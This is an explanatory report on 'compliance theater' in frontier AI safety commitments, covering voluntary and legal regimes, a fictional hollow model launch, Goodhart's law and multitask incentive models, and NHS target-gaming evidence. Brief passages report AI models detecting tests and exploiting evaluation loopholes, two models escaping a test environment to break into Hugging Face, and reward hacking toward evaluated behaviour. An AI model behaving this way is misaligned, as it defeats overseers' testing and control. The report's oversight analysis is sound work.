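# Compliance theater when AI safety commitments are judged by observable outputs

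## What AI developers have promised and what outsiders can check

Compliance theater, or hollow compliance, means meeting the checkable form of a commitment without doing the safety work it is supposed to show. In AI, the term concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too, publish the results and apply safeguards. Most of this work happens inside the company, on unreleased models and under confidentiality agreements, so regulators, researchers, journalists and customers judge it by what they can see, such as a published report or the name of an outside tester. A developer can provide these whether it has done a lot of safety work or very little.

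### The commitments

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the terms. Staff and outside experts would "red-team" new models, which means deliberately attacking and misusing them to find out what harm they could do. The risks to test for included biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Companies would also guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on safety tests and limitations with each significant release. The other four commitments cover information sharing, labels for AI-made images and sound,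 research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House voluntary commitments initially covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For companies that joined from September 2023 onward, they covered only models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time. The commitments carried no penalties, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

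At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced a further set of promises from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The central promise in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was that each company would publish a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The companies also promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development, and nine used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which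 the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025, for instance, was a model's ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree.

In the European Union, by contrast, the underlying duties are law. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code as a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) commits signatories to write a framework, test their models, bring in independent evaluators, apply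 safeguards, and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, by the time a model goes on sale. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

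In the United States, the binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires annual audits by independent third parties. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) presents these audits as the law's main novelty.

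Over three years, some of the promises have become law, but their content has changed less than their legal status. Most of these texts cover tests, outside testers, reports and safeguards.

### From resources to outcomes

A developer puts resources into safety work, such as staff, money, computing time and access to the model. People use these resources for activities such as designing and running tests, building safeguards and trying to break them. Some activities produce observable outputs that outsiders can check, such as a published report, a completed test or a signed access agreement. The intended outcome of a safety commitment is a lower chance of serious harm.

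Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is an activity, and the resulting score becomes an output when the developer publishes it. Testers might quiz the model on the steps of growing a pathogen or set it to break into a practice network, then compare the result with a threshold. The score's value as evidence depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or software tools, so a low score after weak elicitation mostly reflects the testers' effort rather than the model's abilities.

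The system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, is an output, and most readers have no other view of the activities behind it. A safety framework is also an output, but it mostly describes activities still to come. A company that puts one on its website has kept the Seoul promise to publish, but it is much harder to see whether its staff follow the framework when a launch date is near. Outside testing is an activity, but the developer controls the resources for it and decides which version of the model the testers get, for how long and with what tools. The public can usually check only the evaluator's name, and sometimes a report.

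The version tested matters because a model changes during and after training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers often work on an early one while training continues. The developer may later connect the model to tools, put filters around it or train it to refuse certain requests. Samwald and colleagues note in the EU code's glossary that there "may be many different versions of the same model". A sentence in a system card about how "the model" performed can therefore be accurate for one checkpoint and wrong for the product.

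The Seoul text groups its promises under three headings labelled "Outcome": effective risk management, accountability, and appropriate transparency. In this report's terms, most of the promises are activities and outputs. The promise to keep risks below a threshold comes closest to an outcome, but the company sets the threshold and does much of the measuring, with outside input "as appropriate".

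Judging developers directly by outcomes would avoid the problem, but the harms are rare or have not happened yet. Suppose, hypothetically, that each launch carries a 2% chance of catastrophe for a careless developer and a 0.2% chance for a careful one. The careless developer then has a 90% chance of completing five launches without a catastrophe, and the careful one has a 99% chance. Five such launches hardly distinguish them, and waiting for enough launches to do so means accepting the risk in the meantime.

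### What counts as hollow

Compliance is hollow if the output exists but the work it should show was not done, whether the cause was a plan to mislead, a rushed schedule or a team that thought producing the output was enough. Showing intent to mislead usually takes separate evidence, such as internal messages or testimony.

Open breaches and honest failures can look like compliance theater. In an open breach, a company promises a report with every major release, then releases a model without one. Anyone can see that the report is missing, and the company doesn't pretend to comply. In an honest failure, competent people do the work but it goes wrong, as when testers spend two months on a model and miss an ability that users discover in a week.

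Sometimes nobody knows how to do the work well. The White House text described safety evaluations in 2023 as still "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the difficulty has since grown. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer that runs the best available test and gets a misleading result is not engaging in compliance theater. The case is less clear if its staff know that a test is no longer very informative and the company keeps publishing the score as reassurance.

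Some secrecy protects real work. A company that described exactly how it guards its model weights would help a thief, and a full account of how a model was tested for biological-weapons risks could serve as a partial recipe. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold details that would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company initially makes that judgement itself.

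These cases look alike from outside. A developer could publish a system card with a reassuring score after sound work, thin work, an honest attempt that failed, or a careful test that the model detected. It may leave out a detail because it has nothing to show or because it has something to protect. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used public documents to score companies on the White House commitments. They gave a company zero on an item if they found no sufficient documentation, and they acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. A company can also earn a point with a document that describes a practice its staff rarely follow.

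*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. For example, almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing.

Regulators see more than the public does. The AI Office receives each signatory's report without redactions, except where national-security law applies, while the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and it still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through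 the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese-language *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. According to the code itself, adherence does not constitute "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### A fictional launch

Suppose a company called Halden releases a model on 1 June, having made four promises about it.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | A sound way to meet it | A hollow way to meet it |
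|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | The system card gives a score below Halden's threshold for help with biological weapons | Biologists and engineers spend six weeks on the release version, with its refusals removed and search tools attached, and repeat key tests after late changes | Two engineers run an old multiple-choice quiz over a weekend on an April checkpoint and mark every refusal as a wrong answer |
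| Admit outside testers | The system card names an independent laboratory | The laboratory picks its own tests, has a month with the release version and a copy without safeguards, and may publish what it finds | The laboratory has four days with the April checkpoint through the ordinary customer interface and needs Halden's consent to publish |
| Publish results | A 120-page system card appears on launch day | Halden gives methods, sample transcripts, unfavourable results and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold | Halden gives final scores without methods, and most of the pages cover performance at coding and mathematics |
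| Apply safeguards | Halden announces a filter, and reporters see it block a request for weapons advice | A team attacks the filter for weeks, Halden repairs the gaps, and staff track how often attacks succeed after launch | The filter catches obvious phrases in the chat app but does not cover the interface that software developers use, and nobody has attacked it |

For example, the quiz might have 100 questions and a threshold of 60 correct answers, and the model might be able to answer 80 correctly. If the April checkpoint refuses half the questions regardless of content, and each refusal counts as a wrong answer, it scores about 40, well below the threshold. Every number in the system card is accurate, but a user who gets round the refusals after launch has a model that would score 80.

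The EU code has provisions against most of the practices in the hollow column. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, test whether safeguards hold up under attack, and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples from Halden's quiz would probably include a refusal or two, and an attentive official might ask how the engineers had scored them. The public would not see the samples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code as expecting qualified independent evaluators with adequate access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. It also notes that a signatory may go without these evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe to an earlier one,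 or if it cannot secure them after reasonable efforts. An outsider has little way to check how hard Halden tried to find evaluators.

Everything in the hollow column could have happened in good faith. The two engineers may have thought the quiz adequate, and the laboratory may have been able to spare only four days. A bad outcome would not show which kind of testing took place. If a user extracts weapons advice from the model in July, the testing may have been a weekend quiz, or it may have been six weeks of good work that missed something. To distinguish the two, outsiders would need Halden's internal records of which checkpoint the testers used and when, how many hours they spent, what they tried, and what changed in the model afterwards.

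## Why effort moves towards what is measured

Halden, the fictional company with the weekend quiz, has a fixed number of staff hours before its launch on 1 June. Hours spent on the system card produce something that reporters, customers and officials can read, while hours spent repeating a test on the release version leave almost no public trace, even if they do more for safety. If outsiders reward Halden for what they can read, its managers have a reason to move hours from the repeat test to the system card, and they can do that without deciding to mislead anyone. Economists have studied this kind of shift for decades, and their models give fairly exact conditions under which it does harm.

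### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s central banks tried to manage their economies by controlling the quantity of money, which had previously moved fairly predictably with other economic quantities. These relationships then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the oil shock and rising inflation would have explained some weakening, but that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. As a throwaway joke at a 1975 conference in Sydney, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes".

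Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities, a narrower claim than the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the relationship can be real. But it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and it can fail when those institutions change. Suppose a researcher found that companies with long safety reports had few serious incidents before 2023. No regulator was rewarding long reports in those years, so the finding would be a poor guide to what happens once regulators do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines the law in terms of compliance, as people working towards a metric instead of the outcome it was meant to capture.

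The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics in the same decade. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that the more a number is used for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Chicago, one of Campbell's examples, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though officials guarded the vote count elaborately and the census hardly at all. Campbell thought people were right to do so, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while very little had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote.

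Campbell's wording, unlike Goodhart's, includes damage to the work being measured. A padded system card misleads its readers, but safety is unchanged if the padding takes no time from other work. If engineers gave up a useful test to write it, safety falls too. Hospital targets later became a standard example of both misleading measures and damage to the work.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise in the measure, which they write as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Suppose a regulator ranks developers on an index of safety practice and supervises the top scorer least. That company is probably better than average, but it has probably also been lucky, for instance because the graders read its documents generously. If true quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary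 by the same amount, the expected quality of a company that scores two points above average is only one point above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the problem with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and regards this mechanism as the easiest to beat. A regulator who knows how noisy the index is can discount high scores accordingly.

Discounting works less well if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a bell curve, choosing a higher score still tends to bring more of the goal. But if errors follow a power law, so that huge ones are fairly common, and huge differences in true quality are rarer, the top scores come mostly from errors. Among those top scores, the measure and the goal can even be negatively correlated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes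 how pushing the measure higher goes from useful to useless to harmful as errors grow more extreme relative to the goal. Safety tests can have large errors. When Halden marked refusals as wrong answers, a score of 80 became about 40. A regulator who picked out the most reassuring scores in the industry might therefore end up selecting broken tests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low at speeds above their design limit. A developer that has committed to applying safeguards might test its filter against a public list of 500 known attacks. Among filters that block 60% to 90% of the list, those that block more might also stop more new attacks. But if the developer tunes its filter until it blocks all 500, the filter may simply be recognising the wording of the listed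 attacks, and its perfect score would be weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when people pursue a goal by acting on a measure that only shares a cause with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, uses answer length as a hypothetical example. Informative answers might tend to be both good and long, but selecting for length would then produce longer answers that are no better. Judging system cards by page count could likewise make them longer without improving them.

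The spread of safety frameworks may be another example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. When publishing a framework was voluntary and rare, it was some evidence that a company's leaders took catastrophic risk seriously. Now that California requires one from large developers, they will have one whatever their leaders think, so having one no longer distinguishes a careful company from a careless one. The requirement may still improve safety through the work it makes staff do.

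Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An AI developer praised for the number of flaws it fixes could likewise leave some easy flaws in a model and fix them after launch. It could also narrow its definition of a serious incident, or choose a test its model passes from several options. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effects" for cases where the regulator's own reward creates the motive to distort, and separate these from cases where the other party's goals conflicted with the regulator's from the start. Most gaming of safety commitments would be a cobra effect, since a developer has little reason to undercount incidents until somebody judges it by the count.

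Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone to manipulate the measure for their own ends. The other three can occur even when the developer and the regulator both want a safe model. The remedies also differ. Repeating a test reduces noise, but it does not help if the developer chooses which results to publish. Combining measures may help against manipulation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which Goodhart co-wrote, studies algorithms that allocate things such as consumer credit and finds that averaging several models reduces the costs of manipulation.

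From the outside, the mechanisms are harder to tell apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in language model evaluation, warns that the four categories help researchers design tests but do not establish which mechanism caused a given failure.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens to the work that nobody measures, a question Goodhart's law leaves open. In economists' terms, a "principal" wants work done and an "agent" does it. The agent finds the work burdensome, and the principal can see only part of it. In earlier models, the agent usually had one task, and the principal did best by rewarding measured results, though less strongly if the measure was noisy or the agent disliked risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent has several tasks that compete for the same attention.

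Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills and miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write well. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will do some of the unmeasured teaching without extra pay, because they care about it or enjoy it. A bonus for test scores then has two effects. It makes the teacher work harder overall, and it draws time towards the test. If higher-order thinking is unmeasurable, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

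α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets more costly as the teacher does more of it. The bottom of the fraction reduces the bonus if the teacher dislikes risk (r) or the test is noisy (σ²). The top subtracts from B₁ the value of the teaching that the bonus drives out. If that loss exceeds B₁, the formula gives a negative bonus, and in practice the best policy may be no bonus. This can hold even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

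Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why so few contracts contain performance bonuses. Homeowners seldom pay a builder extra for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can easily check the completion date but can hardly measure attention to detail, so a bonus for speed would lead the builder to take less care. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor quality.

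AI developers work under looser incentives than teachers or builders. Their reward for visible safety work comes from press coverage, customers, investors and regulators, and no one adjusts the total reward to account for the work that goes unseen. The agent can be the company, or a safety team whose managers judge it by what it ships. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory with the AI model as the agent, and its effort shifts towards whatever its evaluation covers. Developers may therefore have the same problem with their models that regulators have with developers.

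### A worked example

A small version of the model shows how much the displacement can matter. Let v be a developer's effort on visible safety work, such as writing reports and running tests for publication, and s its effort on unseen work, such as repairing weaknesses that no outsider knows about. Outsiders' reward is worth b to the developer for each unit of v. The developer also has some motivation of its own, worth m for each unit of s. It chooses v and s, neither below zero, to make the following as large as possible:

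b·v + m·s − (v² + s²)/2 − g·v·s

The squared terms mean that each kind of work gets more costly as the developer does more of it. The number g, which must lie between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work interact. If g is positive, visible work makes unseen work more costly, for instance because the same engineers do both. If g is negative, doing one makes the other less costly.

The developer adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. That gives b = v + g·s for visible work and m = s + g·v for unseen work. Solving the pair of equations gives

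v = (b − g·m)/(1 − g²) and s = (m − g·b)/(1 − g²)

as long as both come out positive. If the formula for s gives a negative number, the developer does no unseen work and sets v equal to b. Suppose finally that true safety is 0.2v + s, so that a unit of unseen work does five times as much for safety as a unit of visible work.

| Situation | g | m | b | Visible work v | Unseen work s | True safety |
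|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated developer, modest reward | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Motivated developer, strong reward | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Less motivated developer, modest reward | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Less motivated developer, strong reward | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Visible work helps unseen work, modest reward | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
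| Visible work helps unseen work, strong reward | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

When outsiders double the reward for the motivated developer, its visible work triples and its true safety halves. Anyone who followed only the reports would think the policy had succeeded. With no reward, this developer would do no visible work, put one unit into unseen work and reach a safety level of 1, higher than in either of its rows. Very strong rewards eventually make up some of the loss, because once unseen work has fallen to zero, visible work can't displace any more of it. But b would have to reach 4 before visible work alone brought safety back to 0.8.

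Outsiders still have good reasons to reward visible work. The less motivated developer had little unseen work to lose, and doubling the reward raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Without any reward, neither company would produce visible work, so outsiders could not tell them apart. But visible work can also mislead outsiders. At the modest reward, the less motivated developer produces more visible work than the motivated one (1 against 0.67) but has a quarter of its safety. At the strong reward, the two behave identically. A regulator who chose b for the whole industry would therefore have to weigh the safety gained from careless companies against the safety lost from careful ones.

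The result reverses in the two rows where g is −0.5. A stronger reward for outputs also increases unseen work there, from 2 to 2.67, because each report or published test makes further safety work easier. Safety levels are higher in these rows partly because a negative g makes all work easier, so the two rows are best compared with each other.

### Substitutes or complements in a safety team

Economists call two activities substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether safety activities are substitutes or complements comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 revision of the company's safety framework, and his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes how the earlier version affected the people working under it.

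Some of what Karnofsky reports looks like substitution. In security, the framework led Anthropic to concentrate on guarding its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its network. He worries that the company may have underinvested in the many small, unglamorous repairs that protect against a wider range of attacks. He warns that safety-minded employees often do the work such a policy creates and can lose time for more important things, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable may meet its letter instead of its spirit. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models were below the next thresholds, since crossing them would have required a pause or slowdown, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

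Other parts of his account look like complements. When Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it thought they were adequate. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering the facts in one place showed the staff where their biggest weaknesses were. Later, when colleagues considered loosening a filter or exempting a customer from it, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He also believes that Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with weapons than it would have without the policy, although he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

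Karnofsky has a stake in how these examples are read. His complaints about the old framework were also his case for replacing it, and the success stories reflect well on his employer, Anthropic. Critics who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong pointed to his financial interest in the company, and several argued that the revision broke a promise to pause. Williams and Freund, who are outside the company, largely accept its reasons for the change but note that its new reports still rest mostly on self-reporting. The examples are still useful because they are specific and suggest that a single framework can both raise and lower g within one company.

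The difference seems to depend largely on whether a team can produce the output without doing the work behind it. Anthropic's staff could not explain why the safeguards were adequate without finding out how they worked, so writing the report did some of the safety work. Halden's engineers could run their quiz without learning anything about how a determined person might misuse the model. Timing probably matters too, because in the last two weeks before a launch the number of people who understand the model is fixed, and time spent on the system card is taken from other work. Over a year, pressure for visible results can lead a company to hire more people. Karnofsky credits the security requirement with speeding up the growth of security staff and capacity, which he thinks was good even though he has doubts about some of the priorities.

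Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs. They show that if an employer can divide tasks freely between two workers, it should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing the second away from unmeasured work. For an AI developer, this might mean a reporting office with its own staff and a safety team that nobody judges by its publications. The split has a drawback when doing one kind of work helps with the other. If a separate office had written Anthropic's safeguards report, the people running the safeguards might have learned less from it. And some tasks cannot be divided, because whoever runs a test can always finish faster by being less careful.

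Rules can also change which company does the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. In one worked case, a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone made their final products less safe than they would have been without regulation. A minimum for the general-purpose developer alone raised safety slightly. This is a theoretical result for chosen numbers, but it suggests that a regulator who sees more safety work at one company should check whether its suppliers have cut back on theirs.

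### What a little more of the measure is worth

A measure can track its goal well across companies and still be a poor thing to reward. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed contracts that pay for something other than the principal's real objective and showed that they generally fail to produce the best possible incentives. This holds even if the agent does not mind risk, so noise in the measure is not the only problem. A measure's value as an incentive depends on how closely it moves with the objective when the agent changes what it does, which economists call alignment at the margin.

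Suppose that developers who publish many dangerous-capability tests are, on the whole, safer than those who publish few, and that one developer, Halden, has published 40. Halden can spend next week on a 41st test that nearly duplicates the 40th, or on repeating the five most important tests on the release version of its model. The repeats might reveal a serious change in the model, while Halden would learn almost nothing from the near-duplicate. But only the near-duplicate would raise the count, so a regulator who judges Halden by that count gives it a reason to choose the less useful work, even if the regulator counts without error.

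In the worked example, each extra unit of visible work directly adds 0.2 to safety. But when a stronger reward leads a developer to do that extra unit, the developer also does g fewer units of unseen work. For the motivated developer, g is 0.5, so safety falls by 0.3 overall. More generally, while a developer is doing both kinds of work, a stronger reward improves safety only if each extra unit of visible work directly adds more than g to safety.

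Regulators and customers can therefore change what earns the reward instead of making it larger or smaller. They might count a test only if the developer ran it on the release version and kept full logs for inspection. Each unit of visible work would then include more of the work that used to go unseen. If its direct value rose from 0.2 to 0.6, with g still at 0.5, doubling the reward would raise the motivated developer's safety from 1.07 to 1.20 instead of halving it. The improvement would last only as long as convincing logs were hard to produce without doing the test properly.

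## What performance targets did in public services

The multitask model predicts that people will neglect unmeasured work if the rewards for measured work are strong enough, but it doesn't predict how often this happens or how much harm it does. Some of the best evidence comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most of the country's health care. Its services, such as hospitals and ambulances, are run by public bodies called trusts. From 2001 the government rated each trust every year, giving it up to three stars based on about 50 kinds of targets. It published the ratings, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it to a milder version of Soviet planning.

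### Ratchet, threshold and distortion effects

Bevan and Hood examined whether three effects seen in Soviet industry also occurred in English health care. One was the ratchet effect, in which planners base next year's target on this year's result, so a manager who expects to stay in the job has a reason not to do too well. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%.

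A threshold effect occurs when every organisation faces the same standard. Those below it have a reason to improve, but those above it can relax, so results cluster around the standard. Planners can try to avoid this by basing each organisation's target on its own past results, but that brings back the ratchet effect.

Output distortion means meeting a target by neglecting something the target doesn't measure. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair about a side effect of the target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many practices had stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead, so their patients could not book a visit for the following week.

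According to Bevan and Hood, governing by targets relies on synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. They borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials, which can be read directly, and "tin openers", which only give a reason to look inside. Ambulance response time seems to be a dial. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, since a high rate may mean poor care or sicker patients. Nobody had usable data on much of what matters in a hospital. A trust could therefore earn three stars while one of its clinical services was scandalously poor, and one study found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

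Government by targets also depends on gaming being rare. Bevan and Hood thought many managers shared the government's aims but would game a target if they had a reason and an opportunity, and that honest managers could learn from watching them that honesty put them at a disadvantage. When a trust reported that it had met its targets, the government could not tell whether all was well, whether unmeasured care had suffered, whether staff had met the targets as written without serving their purpose, or whether the figures were false.

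### Ambulances, emergency departments and waiting lists

From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some reached only 40% in that time. After the target became central to the services' star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Government inspectors then examined the recorded times. The number of responses should fall gradually from one minute to the next, but some services had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the target. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. Services also disagreed about when to start timing a response, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some trusts allegedly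 moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the overall percentage of calls that met the target but make rural patients wait longer.

At least some of the improvement was probably real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same eight-minute target but did not rate their services publicly, and *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that England met the target while the other three missed it by wide margins. But the reported times alone cannot show how much of England's lead came from faster ambulances and how much from the corrections.

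A fast ambulance response did not always matter much to the patient. According to the BBC's *How scrapping targets could help ambulances*, ambulance managers later argued that a stroke patient needs to reach a properly equipped stroke unit within an hour, and that it makes little difference whether the crew arrives in eight minutes or twelve. In July 2017 NHS England announced new standards based on clinical need. Services have consistently missed them since early 2021, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*.

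Hospital emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had.

Gaming may not explain the whole gap. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that many hospitals recorded times on systems older than the target. But doctors and inspectors described specific ways that hospitals gamed the targets. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people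 needed. To meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, staff put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The most serious harm Bevan and Hood describe occurred without false figures, at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

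In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Much of this gaming was discovered by chance because nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings, a gap Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". They suggest that a suspicious reader might think ministers preferred not to look. They conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine or how much unmeasured care had worsened as a result, not that the targets had failed.

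### Comparing England with Scotland

England set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned operations in 2000–01 and cut it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had run its health service under the same policies until it gained control of its own in 1999, and it did not adopt England's target regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimates the effect of the targets by subtracting the change in Scotland's waits from the change in England's. This assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel.

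By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Much of that difference came from waits growing longer in Scotland, so the result depends on whether English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. Similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland suggest that they would have.

Propper and colleagues then looked for the damage that critics had predicted. They checked whether English hospitals had shortened their waiting lists by treating fewer people, and found that planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland. Patients did not leave hospital sooner, and emergency admissions did not fall. The researchers also used death records, which managers could not improve by editing a waiting list. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from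 an average of about 1.7%, and deaths after a heart attack fell by 2.1 points, from about 15.8%. The comparison was inconclusive on whether very urgent patients waited longer, because the two countries had begun to diverge before the targets started.

The researchers compared English hospitals with each other to check that the targets were responsible, rather than some other difference between the countries. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the limit unless it treated them within three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%, or about 40 patients a quarter at an average hospital. But hospitals also temporarily suspended about 2% more patients from their waiting lists and removed about 2.7% more entirely, and neither group counted towards the target.

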